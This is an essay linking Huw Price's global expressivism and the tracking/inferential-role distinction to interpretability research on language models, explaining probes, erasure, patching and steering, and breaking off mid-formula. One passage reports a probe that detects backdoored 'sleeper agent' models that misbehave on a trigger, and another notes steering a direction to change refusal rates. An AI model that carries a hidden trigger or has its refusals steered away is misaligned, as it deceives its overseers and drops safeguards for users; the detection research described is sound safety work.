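# Internal representations in neural networks and pragmatist doubts about representation

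## Expressivism about assertion, and what researchers look for inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks. They report, based on measurements, that a network represents the colour red, a city's location, or whether a sentence is true. In the philosophy of language, a pragmatist tradition doubts that representation explains what it means to say something. Global expressivism, which the philosopher Huw Price defends, takes this doubt furthest. It explains the meaning of every kind of assertion by what speakers do with it, and does not treat what the assertion represents as a basic part of the explanation. Whether the interpretability results bear on this view depends on what each side means by "represent".

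### The sticker book

Price criticizes representationalism, the view that the function of statements is to represent states of affairs, and that this explains what they mean. Price compares it to a child's sticker book, in which the child matches each sticker to its place in a scene. The world is the scene, statements are the stickers, and a true statement is one with a match. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, describes representationalism as the view that truth and reference are substantial relations between pieces of language or thought and things in the world, and that these relations have an explanatory role.

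This seems fine for "there is a tree by the gate". But if we take the world to be as science describes it, many statements have nothing obvious to correspond to. It is hard to say where that world contains the wrongness of cruelty, the number seven, or the fact that a match would have lit if someone had struck it. Philosophers call these placement problems. Someone who still wants statements to correspond to the world can argue that wrongness is a natural property, such as a tendency to cause suffering, but must then explain why people who agree about the suffering still disagree about the wrongness. The alternatives are to treat all moral claims as false or to add things to the world that no science mentions.

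Expressivists deny that statements with no obvious counterpart in the world are meant to describe it. On their view, "Cruelty is wrong" expresses a state of mind, roughly a settled disapproval of cruelty. They explain the statement's meaning through that state and the point of sharing it with others, so they don't need to find a property of wrongness in the world for the statement to match.

Expressivism about value is easily confused with subjectivism, the view that "cruelty is wrong" means "I disapprove of cruelty". *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (Price 2026) reprints a 1999 lecture that separates the two with an example about colour. When a speaker looks at a ripe tomato and says "That's red", certain things happen in the speaker's visual system. A theorist can mention these events in a use-condition, which describes what typically or properly goes on in someone who says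 the sentence. Or the theorist can put them into the content, so that "That's red" reports a state of the speaker's visual system, or the tomato's disposition to produce such a state. Similarly, expressivists about value put the disapproval in the use-condition, while subjectivists put it into the content. A use-condition is one part of a use-rule, which describes how a word is used and also covers what follows from it and what it is for.

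### Local expressivism and the right to say "true"

Most expressivists apply their view only to some subjects, a position called local expressivism. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the best-known defenders of expressivism about ethics, think that moral claims need an expressivist explanation but that claims about trees and tables really do represent. Local expressivism depends on a division between properly descriptive statements and all others, which philosophers, following Robert Kraut, call a bifurcation.

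The local expressivist must explain why moral talk looks so much like descriptive talk. People call moral claims true and false, argue from them to conclusions, and put them inside larger sentences, such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong". Someone can assert that conditional without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" cannot simply express disapproval there. Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to explain all of this starting from the attitudes that moral claims express. If it succeeds, the expressivist is entitled to call moral claims true without first assuming moral facts for them to match. A quasi-realist can even say that cruelty would still be wrong if everybody approved of it, since this is another moral claim, expressing a refusal to let one's opposition to cruelty depend on what people think.

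Deflationism makes the expressivist's job much easier. A deflationist holds that "true" and "refers" name no substantial relation to the world, and that calling "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white. "True" is still useful because it lets people endorse claims they cannot repeat one by one, as in "everything she told the court was true". If deflationists are right, anyone prepared to say that cruelty is wrong may also say that it is true that cruelty is wrong.

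### How the local view comes under pressure to go global

Price thinks that local expressivists cannot limit their expressivism to areas like ethics, partly because of their deflationism. They need to say what physics has that ethics lacks. They can't say that physics is true and ethics is not, because deflationism allows moral claims to be true. Nor can they say that only physics states facts, if "it is a fact that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing to "cruelty is wrong". The same problem seems to arise for "describes" and "represents". A more serious problem for the local view is that if these notions are too thin to explain anything about ethics, they are also too thin to explain anything about physics.

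Price's other argument assumes that quasi-realists can explain why creatures like us put attitudes into declarative sentences and call those sentences true or false. On their account, we do so because it lets us notice when we disagree, argue it out and coordinate. Social creatures have at least as much reason to align their beliefs about where the water is, so the same explanation should work for those beliefs. A local expressivist may reply that talk of water has some further representational feature that the explanation leaves out. Price answers that this feature must show up in how people use such talk, and that if moral talk lacks it, quasi-realists never fully explained why moral talk looks representational. Critics have resisted both arguments, mainly on the ground that states can causally track things in the world even if deflationism about truth is correct.

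Price expects different kinds of talk to have different functions, so global expressivism need not treat "there is a tree by the gate" as an expression of approval, and it does not deny that there are trees. In the 1999 lecture, he suggests that differences in function may sometimes explain the apparent differences between the things talked about. For example, normative facts might seem unlike other facts because of what normative concepts do in our lives. Knowles describes the accompanying outlook as subject naturalism. Object naturalists ask what in the scientific world "good" or "cause" refers to, while subject naturalists ask why natural creatures like us came to talk this way and what the talk does for us, and they often answer with a genealogy.

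Price also thinks that object naturalism is shaky by scientific standards, because its questions assume a reference relation that science would have to vindicate. Knowles sees a similarity to Hilary Putnam, who argued that a theory of reference ("reference is such-and-such a causal relation") is just more words, whose own reference can also be questioned.

Even truth gets a function. Price imagines a tribe, the Mo'ans, short for "merely opinionated asserters". They criticise one another for insincerity and for holding opinions without good personal reasons, but for nothing else. When two well-justified Mo'ans contradict each other, they shrug and move on. We mostly do not, and Price concludes that we follow a further norm: if you sincerely and reasonably say something false, you have still gone wrong. The norm makes disagreement matter and pushes people to settle it, and it needs no substantial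 relation of correspondence. (It lapses for ice-cream flavours, where people disagree and nobody thinks anyone is at fault.)

Knowles develops an objection to this account of truth from work by Paul Showler. Knowles thinks that if we learned that we censure each other only because doing so promotes useful agreement, we probably wouldn't carry on, at least not in the same spirit. Knowles also thinks that the only fuller account of the norm's function that would save it appeals to our capacity to track the truth in our natural environments. That seems to bring back the bifurcation between talk that is answerable to the world and talk that isn't. This is a serious difficulty for Price, though it depends on the empirical guess that knowing the explanation would weaken the practice.

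Robert Brandom, whose own theory of meaning begins with inference, defines representationalism as the view that representation has a fundamental explanatory role in semantics, the theory of meaning. The global view rejects representationalism in this sense. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper that applies Brandom to language models, describes the global view as reversing the order of explanation: representation does occur, but it is explained by the practice in which people give and assess reasons. So finding a representation in a brain or a machine does not refute the view. To refute it, someone would have to show that representation explains meaning and is not itself explained by use.

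### How a language model comes to have insides worth studying

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to "Paris", and if the text does continue with "Paris", the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.51, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text,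 so the model lowers its penalty on a document full of falsehoods by predicting those falsehoods.

Developers follow this with post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more answers that the second network scores highly. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic checker can supply the score instead. Post-training thus adds pressure to give answers that people approve of and, where answers can be checked automatically, answers that are correct.

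Neither stage tells the model how to organise its internal activity. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, often thousands of them, and each layer adds to it:

new list = old list + output of the attention step + output of the feed-forward step

The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward step transforms the information at each position. The numbers produced at any stage are the model's activations. A list of numbers is a vector, so one can also treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and talk about directions in that space.

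### Features, probes and interventions

Researchers first hoped to understand networks one unit, or "neuron", at a time, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A leading explanation, still a hypothesis, is that networks fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions nearly perpendicular. Researchers therefore look mostly for features, which are directions or other structures in the activity that they match to a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more strictly in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Its activation must both predict the presence or expression of the concept and be causally relevant to it. A structure can meet the first condition but not the second, and researchers use different tools to test each.

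McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a two-dimensional toy example in which the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8]. If concepts combine by vector addition, the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations like these. Suppose a probe for *dogs* has weights that happen to equal the *dogs* vector. The probe multiplies the activations by its weights entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives 2.0 × 2.6 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 4.75 for "dogs jump" and 0.66 for *jump* alone, so any cut-off between those values distinguishes the two.

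Probes can work very well in real models. Barez and colleagues describe one that Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team took the average activations for prompts in which an assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers "no". None of these prompts contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which measures how often a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than an untriggered one.

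This success at detection leaves open whether the model uses the direction. A probe may pick up information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output. A complicated probe may even compute the property from information that the network never combines, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

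To find out what information a model uses, researchers use interventions, in which they change the model's internal activity and observe how the output changes. One method erases a direction. In the toy case, removing the component along the *dogs* direction turns [2.6, 1.5] into roughly [0.28, 1.85], and the *dogs* probe now gives zero. The result is not quite the *jump* vector, [0.6, 1.8], because the two directions are not perpendicular and removing *dogs* also removes a little of *jump*. Barez and colleagues warn that erasure in real networks can damage neighbouring concepts or leave traces of its target. If the output does not change, that is weak evidence that the model ignored the information, because it may have used another copy.

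Researchers can also patch, which means copying the relevant part of the activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Or they can steer, which means adding a direction to the activity or subtracting one from it. Steering with a single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, though Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only or the complete way the model encodes refusal.

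Simple addition cannot fully explain how networks represent sentences, because the vectors for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* have the same sum whoever does the chasing. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine each word's vector with a vector for its grammatical position before adding. They tested this on language models by editing the internal vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" moved from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then continued as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The researchers had predicted this change in behaviour from their claim about internal structure, so the result is much better evidence for the claim than a successful probe would be.

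### What would the one have to do with the other?

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) classes language models as anti-representationalist, on the grounds that they derive vectors for meanings from contexts within language and presuppose nothing outside it. This is a fair description of how pretraining works, but it does not settle what pretraining produces. A network trained only on text might still develop states that vary with things the text is about.

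*Asymmetric Communication* grants that a machine's internal model of the world may be as rich as one likes. It argues that such a model is still "a representation without a practice", so enriching it brings the system no closer to meaning. This conclusion follows if Brandom is right about meaning. Because the argument assumes his account, it gives that account no independent support, and no probe or intervention could count against the conclusion.

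A representationalist will take the experiments to suggest the opposite. Developers trained these systems to predict words, and researchers found structures inside them that they match to colours, places and truth. Perhaps competence with language requires representing the world, and an explanation of what sentences mean should start with representation. That argument depends on the sense in which the structures represent. A feature might represent by tracking something in an environment, through its inferential role among the network's other states, or both. The argument also depends on whether representation, in whichever sense the experiments establish, helps explain assertion in any of the ways global expressivists say it cannot.

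## Two notions of representation, and whether they ever coincide

Price thinks that philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "representation" for two different things. In *Gibbard on Quasi-realism and Global Expressivism*, he calls them e-representation, which concerns links between a system and its environment, and i-representation, which concerns links among items within the system. Plainer names for them are tracking and inferential role. Price accepts that both exist and are worth studying, but denies that they are aspects of a single relation between words and the world that could serve as truth or reference.

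### Gauges and sentences

A fuel gauge's needle rises and falls with the fuel in the tank, and a barometer's reading with the air pressure. Both are examples of tracking, in which a feature of one thing varies, or has the function of varying, with a condition in its environment. Gauges get their functions from designers, and animals get theirs from evolution. In animals, the condition may also be inside the body, as with thirst and pain.

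A sentence has its inferential role because of its links to other sentences. "The tank is empty" follows from "We have burned all the fuel" and rules out "There is half a tank left". Together with "The car needs fuel to run", it supports "We will have to walk". For Price, these links may be causal, computational or inferential, and they may be social, running between speakers. He calls this notion of representation internal only because the theorist looks at the network of links and ignores how it relates to the world. For assertions, Price likes Brandom's description of the network as a game of giving and asking for reasons.

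An item can have either of these without the other. The needle of a fuel gauge tracks the fuel level, but the gauge doesn't reason from it. "Seven is prime" has a rich inferential role, but it is hard to name anything in a speaker's surroundings that its use varies with. "There is a tree by the gate" has both when someone says it while looking at the gate.

### A new place to draw the line

Price proposes that all assertions have an inferential role and that only some of them also track things. This divides assertions into two kinds, although Price attacks the division that local expressivists draw. Deflationism undermines their division but not Price's, because it is a view about words like "true" and "describes" and does not affect causal covariation. Price therefore agrees with critics who object that states can track things even if deflationism is correct, and disagrees only if they add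 that truth or reference consists in tracking.

An earlier version of the proposal, from 1994, distinguished minimal descriptions from natural descriptions. A minimal description is any utterance that can be true or false in the deflationary sense. A natural description also functions to signal some condition in the speaker's physical environment. Price used this distinction to restate the expressivists' point. In his version, moral judgements are minimal descriptions, and people mistake them for natural ones.

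Price recommends treating the two senses of "represents" like the two senses of "fruit". For a botanist, a fruit is the part of a plant that develops from the flower and holds the seeds, so tomatoes and pea pods are fruit. For a cook, fruit is roughly what goes into a dessert, which excludes tomatoes but includes rhubarb, a stalk. Apples are fruit in both senses, but nobody concludes that, for apples, being good in a pie is the same thing as developing from a flower. Once somebody knows both definitions, there is no further question about whether a tomato is really a fruit.

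In *Pluralism, 'world' and the primacy of science*, Price (2013) warns against treating the two notions as parts of a single one. Price also thinks it is useful to separate them, because tracking then becomes just one of the jobs an assertion can have. A causal claim, for example, might instead express our habits of expectation. Price therefore works at two levels. The upper level concerns the job all assertions share, which is to encourage useful agreement. The lower level concerns the particular jobs of different kinds of talk, including tracking.

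Price's global expressivism differs from local expressivism over what tracking explains, though both say that talk of trees is tied to the environment in a way that moral talk is not. A local expressivist can say that "tree" refers to trees because it tracks them. Price says that some uses of "tree" track trees, and that this is part of an account of how we use the word. Zhu (2024), in *Beyond 'All or Some'*, argues that local and global expressivists really do disagree, though some philosophers have suspected that their dispute is empty.

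### Two ways to be answerable to something outside

Price thinks that something outside the speaker can constrain assertion even if assertion is not a kind of tracking. To argue otherwise is, in his view, to confuse two kinds of external constraint. Covariation with an object constrains a signal. The fuel level moves the needle whether or not anyone cares about getting it right. Norms that speakers accept within the practice of giving reasons constrain what they assert. Someone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it if challenged and to withdraw it if the defence fails. Speakers also accept the norm that the Mo'ans lack, that a sincere and well-justified claim can still be wrong.

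That norm applies to "cruelty is wrong" and "seven is prime" as much as to "there is a tree by the gate". So the fact that assertions are held to a standard outside the speaker doesn't show that they all track something in the environment.

The difference is clearest in cases of error. Suppose the float in a fuel tank sticks, and the needle stays at the halfway mark while the car burns the last of its fuel. The needle is wrong only because its function is to vary with the fuel. If we considered only covariation, we could equally say that the needle tracks the float's position perfectly, and there would be no error. The needle also cannot give reasons for its reading.

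Now suppose the driver looks at the gauge and says "We have half a tank". The driver's eyes work, and trusting the gauge is reasonable, but the claim is false. A passenger who has checked the tank can point this out, and the driver should then withdraw the claim. The same stuck float caused both the gauge's error and the driver's, so the two are easy to confuse. The passenger might also say that it was irresponsible to set out without checking. If the driver denies this, they contradict each other, and by the norms of assertion one of them is mistaken. But if expressivists are right about moral talk, this mistake need not involve any instrument or sense organ failing to track something.

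Price also thinks that two puzzles about what exactly something represents only look alike, though philosophers often compare them. In the first, a frog snaps at flies but also at small black pellets. If its visual system tracks flies, it misrepresents the pellets, but if it tracks small black objects, it makes no mistake. In the second, which comes from W. V. Quine, a field linguist hears speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past and wonders whether the word denotes rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Price separates the puzzles because the linguist is interpreting people who make claims and draw conclusions from them, while the frog puzzle is about how an animal tracks its surroundings.

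### Sellars on picturing and truth

Price models this distinction on one made by Wilfrid Sellars, a twentieth-century American philosopher who also influenced Brandom. Sellars had two notions of truth. The broad one, which he called semantic assertibility, counts a claim as true if the rules of the language make it correct to assert. It applies to empirical, mathematical and moral claims alike. The narrow one, picturing, applies only to what Sellars called matter-of-factual language. Picturing is a natural relation between pieces of language, considered simply as objects, and other objects in the environment. Sellars connected it with the way animals represent their surroundings.

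A ship's log illustrates the difference. An observer who treated the entries only as ink marks could discover that marks of one shape occur wherever there was fog and marks of another wherever there was a gale. This match is a fact about ink and weather. The question of whether the entry "fog at noon" is true belongs to the practice in which people make, challenge and rely on such claims, and they answer it by saying whether there was fog at noon.

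Sellars needed picturing because an account of meaning and truth that mentions only the rules of a language can seem to leave the language unconnected to the world. Picturing connects basic empirical talk to nature, but Sellars distinguished it from truth and reference, writing that it "belongs in quite a different box from the concepts of denotation and truth".

Price adds that a theorist should approach the two boxes differently. "True" and "refers" are words in ordinary use, so the theorist should ask the subject naturalist's questions about them. Picturing is a relation that a theorist postulates to explain how part of our language works, and ordinary speakers may have no word for it. The theorist studies the relation itself, like any other natural relation. Price calls picturing and tracking "cousins", without insisting that they are exactly the same.

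Sellars's followers disagree about whether to keep both notions of representation. O'Shea describes a split between Ruth Millikan, who defends picturing as a kind of mapping between representations and the world, and Richard Rorty and Brandom, who reject it. O'Shea tries to reconcile Millikan's side with Brandom's. Price also takes a middle position, since he keeps picturing but gives it no part in defining reference.

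### Gibbard's case for a single notion

Allan Gibbard accepts most of this but thinks the two notions coincide for some words. In a 2015 chapter that Price quotes, Gibbard offers a single paradigm of representation, which is keeping track of where things are. When we look at a checkerboard and get the arrangement of the checkers right, our thinking corresponds to their layout, and this correspondence gives the thinking its content. Gibbard holds that good science extends the paradigm to other subjects and that ethical thinking resembles it in a misleading way.

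Gibbard's argument starts from a gap in deflationism. A deflationist can explain to an English speaker what it is for "Snow is white" to be true, but that explanation doesn't cover Pierre's sentence "La neige est blanche". The English speaker needs some relation between Pierre's words and English ones. That relation is co-reference, which holds between Pierre's "je" and Gibbard's word "Pierre" because both refer to the same person. Sameness of meaning is not enough, because "Je suis français" means the same as "I'm French", yet the French sentence is true when Pierre says it and the English one is false when Gibbard says it. The rest of the argument, given next, uses "denotes" for reference in the ordinary sense that applies to every subject.

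1. To apply deflationary truth beyond one's own present language, one needs the relation of co-reference.
2. Some words track things. Gibbard's "London" and Pierre's "Londres" both track London.
3. For such words, tracking the same thing explains co-reference.
4. By deflation, "London" denotes London. "Londres" co-refers with "London", so it denotes London too, which is also what it tracks.
5. To say that words co-refer is to license people to substitute one for the other, and words that track the same thing are substitutable. So for these words, tracking counts as denoting.

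The second step fails for ethical words if expressivists are right about them. Pierre's "bon" co-refers with "good", but Gibbard thinks it would be a sham explanation to say that both words track goodness. They co-refer because they play corresponding parts in expressing what people favour. Someone who rejects both "Hitler is good" and "Hitler est bon" disagrees with the same attitude in each case, namely favouring Hitler. Pierre's "bonté" still denotes goodness, by co-reference and deflation, but the explanation doesn't involve tracking. Gibbard therefore claims to be both a representationalist about some vocabulary and a global expressivist.

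### Price's answer: the same use-rule

In his treatment of ethics, Gibbard explains that "good" and "bon" co-refer because they have the same use-rule. Price thinks this explanation will work everywhere. "London" and "Londres" also have the same use-rule, so it covers them too. Gibbard's appeal to tracking, Price writes, "cites more than the explanation actually needs". Price used the same argument against Blackburn and here applies it to reference.

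Price also notices that Gibbard uses "coincide" in two senses. The fourth step shows, at most, that "Londres" denotes the same city that it tracks, not that denoting and tracking are the same relation. Expressivists have a special reason to be careful here, because even if everything a speaker approves of belonged to some natural class, it would not follow that goodness, as the speaker understands it, is membership of that class.

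One objection is that the use-rule for a word like "London" presumably involves tracking, while the rule for "good" does not, so tracking may be reference after all where it appears in the rule. Price answers with a model that Michael Williams developed from Sellars, in which a use-rule has three clauses. The inferential clause covers moves within the language, such as the step from "it is red" to "it is coloured". The epistemological clause covers, roughly, how speakers enter and leave the vocabulary, including what entitles them to a claim. The functional clause covers what this kind of talk does for them.

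Williams includes tracking in the epistemological clause of his account of "red" as a word for reporting what people see. A competent speaker must be reliably disposed, given the right conditions and motivation, to report that something is red only when a red thing is in view. Such reports generally need no justification, though special circumstances can open them to challenge. According to the functional clause, they also express reliable reactions to the speaker's surroundings.

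A shopper holds up a jumper and says "It's red". Normally the shopper doesn't have to justify this. If a friend points out that the shop has pink lighting, the shopper must then justify the claim, and may carry the jumper to the door to check it in daylight. If it still looks red, the claim stands, and the shopper can conclude that the jumper won't match a green coat. The shopper's eyes and training connect the report to the jumper, and without that connection the word could not have this use. But the rule for using "red" includes nothing about reference. According to Williams, the relations between word and world that it does include are causal, not semantic, and they are not what makes "red" refer to red things.

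As a test, Price replaces "has a reliable disposition to report that something is red only when a red thing is in view" with "reliably uses 'red' to denote red things". The rule then loses what was distinctive about the reporting use. A speaker who has been blind from birth can use "red" to denote red things, for example by asking a shop assistant for a red jumper, but can't report colours by sight. Price concludes that "track" and "denote" are not interchangeable here, and so do not co-refer by Gibbard's own standard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because words that pick out the same thing can differ in what they explain. For example, water is H2O, but if a chemist explains why ice floats by describing the shape of H2O molecules, replacing "H2O" with "water" throughout would lose the explanation.

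Price has a better argument, which draws on Gibbard's own expressivism. According to the emotivist's use-rule for "That's good", people say it, in normal circumstances, when they have a favourable attitude. This rule also describes a reliable relation between words and part of the world, though that part is in the speaker's head. In 1998 Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit used this kind of relation to challenge expressivism. If "X is good" is a conventional sign that the speaker approves of X, they argued, then it is equivalent to "I approve of X", and expressivism collapses into subjectivism. To resist this argument, Gibbard must distinguish the circumstances in which people say something from what they say. Price asks why Gibbard drops that distinction when the circumstances are outside the head.

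The same problem affects the fifth step of Gibbard's argument. Words that express the same attitude are substitutable for each other, just as words that track the same thing are. So if substitutability turned tracking into denoting, it would also turn expressing an attitude into denoting, which no expressivist can accept. This seems to me decisive against Gibbard's argument as it stands. The objection does not work against a representationalist who is not an expressivist about ethics, or who has an independent reason to treat causal links to cities differently from causal links to attitudes.

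### Could we decide to call tracking "denoting"?

Gibbard also remarks that when we say tracking is denoting, we are saying how to use our words. Price considers reading this as a recommendation to treat "track" and "denote" as interchangeable when we talk about the natural world.

Price thinks it would be reckless to adopt the recommendation while theories of tracking are so unsettled. He adapts an argument that Stephen Stich made about philosophers who deny that there are beliefs and desires. If they mean that the word "belief" does not refer to anything, nobody can assess their claim without first settling on a theory of reference, and that may never happen. Stich's solution was to drop the talk of reference and ask directly whether there are beliefs. That solution isn't available here, because tracking is itself the relation in question. Tying the everyday notion of reference to tracking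 would make that notion depend on how disputes about frogs and flies turn out.

Price also doubts that Gibbard could accept the identification and remain a global expressivist. Gibbard holds that an expressivist explanation can't specify the state of mind a sentence expresses by citing its content, because saying that "stealing is wrong" expresses the belief that stealing is wrong explains nothing. But if "London" refers by tracking, a theory like Millikan's, which explains content through biological function, might supply the content of "London is large" in advance, and a theorist could then say that the sentence expresses the belief with that content. Content would then explain how we use sentences about the natural world, whereas global expressivists want to explain content in terms of use. Price thinks Gibbard has said little or nothing to rule this out.

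### What the answer leaves open

Sameness of use-rule does not fully explain co-reference, as Gibbard's own example shows. Pierre's "je" and Gibbard's "Pierre" refer to the same man but have very different use-rules, since any French speaker can use "je" to talk about himself or herself. Pierre's "je" and Gibbard's "I" have the same use-rule but refer to different people. The explanation also has trouble with proper names such as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which were names for the evening star and the morning star. Astronomers had to establish that both are Venus, and nobody could have found this out by comparing the rules for the two names.

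Price can answer with another part of Gibbard's work. In the 2012 book *Meaning and Normativity*, Gibbard argues that what needs explaining is how a hearer takes words to co-refer, and that this is a way of relying on other people's beliefs. A hearer who takes Pierre's "je" to go with the name "Pierre" will move from trusting "Je suis français" to believing that Pierre is French. Price thinks a deflationist needs nothing more than this. The account handles the example but leaves open why people match up words as they do, and why acting on the results works so well. Price grants that something substantial in the background must explain this. For "London" and "Londres", the obvious candidate is that both speakers are keeping track of the same city.

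It is also unclear how to tell use-rules apart without relying on tracking. There is a London in Ontario as well as one in England. People in both cities use the name in much the same way, to give directions, complain about the traffic and say where home is. If they were following the same rule, Price's account would imply that the two names co-refer, which they don't. So the rules must differ, and the clearest difference is which city each speaker's use of the name is connected to. Price allows that co-reference depends "in some sense" on whatever appears in the use-rule, and denies only that reference *is* tracking. A representationalist can concede this, because it may be enough to hold that tracking explains why "Londres" refers to the city on the Thames.

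Price would reply that tracking plays this explanatory role within an account of use, so the explanation still runs from use to meaning. Whether that is good enough depends on what an expressivist explanation may contain. Expressivists who accept deflationism become hard to tell apart from realists, and Simpson (2017) responds to this problem by requiring them to keep representation, and anything to which it could plausibly reduce, out of their explanations. Reliable covariation with red things is a leading candidate for what representation reduces to. By this standard, Williams's rule for "red" is not expressivist, while the emotivist's rule for "good" might be, and the overall picture is a local expressivism. Williams and Price apply a looser standard, which excludes reference but admits causal relations. They need some argument for it beyond the fact that the word "refers" does not occur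 in the rule.

A related worry comes from Donald Davidson's view that, in the simplest cases, what our beliefs are about is partly fixed by their causes, which two people share when they respond to the same object and to each other. If so, the conditions in which people say "That's red" might partly determine the content of what they say, and Price could not separate use-conditions from content as sharply as the 1999 lecture did. Price discusses an objection of this kind in the 2026 paper and argues that Davidson would not have endorsed it.

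Gibbard thinks tracking might also explain some of the structure of reasoning. In an old story, a dog following a scent comes to a fork in the road. It sniffs one path, finds nothing, and runs down the other without sniffing. If animals without language do something like this, then the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" may have begun with creatures keeping track of where things are. Price finds the suggestion attractive, and allows that assertion might have begun as a tool for coordinating tracking states and kept some of its general features from then. This would not make moral claims tracking states, just as feathers that first kept an animal warm need not still have that as their main function. But it would give tracking a basic place in the history of all assertion. Price can accept this only if tracking falls short of the kind of content that sentences have. Whether it does is hard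 to judge without a better account of what makes a state in a frog, a person or a network track one thing rather than another.

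## When a feature in a network tracks something

A feature needs more than the correlation a probe detects to count as tracking a property, because almost everything correlates with something else. For example, the needle of a fuel gauge and the fuel in the tank carry the same amount of information about each other, yet nobody thinks that the fuel represents the needle.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for a network's activity to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Many philosophers of cognitive science accept conditions like these, and Harding turns each into a test that researchers can run.

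Grammatical number makes a good test case. English verbs agree with their subjects, so "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" and "The key to the cabinets" with "is". To choose the right verb, a network must use the number of the subject and ignore the noun next to the verb. Because number is a property of sentences, the example doesn't show whether a network trained on text can track anything outside language.

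### Information, use and error

Activity carries information about a subject's number if learning the activity reduces uncertainty about the number. Mutual information measures the reduction:

information = uncertainty about the number − uncertainty that remains once the activity is known

If half the sentences in a set have plural subjects, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given subject is singular or plural. An activation that matches the subject's number nine times in ten, for singular and plural subjects alike, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. Researchers can't easily calculate this for real activations, so they train a probe. Harding counts the first condition as met if the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set.

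Testing the second condition requires an intervention that removes the information. If the network uses that information, its output should get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If both go to 50% after the removal, the model was probably using the subject's number. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it may be doing worse at the task, but the change is unrelated to number, and the intervention has probably damaged something else. Harding therefore requires the intervention to leave information about other properties roughly as it was.

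The third condition distinguishes wrong information from missing information. Activity misrepresents a plural subject as singular if it leads later layers to treat the subject as singular. To test for this, researchers correct only that activity and see whether the output improves.

The table below applies these tests to an invented network. The network has two activations, A and B, which are normally both +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. It computes the score 2 × A + 0 × B, then gives "are" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and "is" the remaining probability. The subject is plural in every row.

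| Situation | A | B | Score | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reverse A | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| A nearby singular noun disturbs A | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Correct A in that sentence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from B but less accurately from A, which the nearby noun can disturb. But the network multiplies B by zero, so it doesn't use B. A researcher who looked only for the most accurate probe would choose B, although A determines the verb.

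### The same tests on real networks

Real networks also contain information that they don't use, which Barez and colleagues describe as "leftover" from earlier processing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found such information in Pythia-70M, a small language model. When they removed certain features from plural nouns, the model produced singular verbs. Other features also marked plural nouns but didn't affect the verb. Interventions on the features for singular nouns worked less well, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. If so, removing the plural mark makes the rest of the network process the subject as singular, whereas removing A left the number open.

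The gap between decoding and use also appears outside grammar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false into smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image networks that count objects. Patching activity in the middle layers changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from that activity. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

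For grammatical number, researchers have run every test in the table. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies BERT, a language model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. Simple probes could recover a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. The researchers erased the direction a probe had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no simple probe could recover the number. BERT then became worse at choosing verbs. BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs, so erasing the verb directions from a noun did no harm. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, take the erasure results as strong evidence that the model causally uses the information.

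Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number instead of erasing it:

new activity = old activity − α × (the part of it that lies along the number directions)

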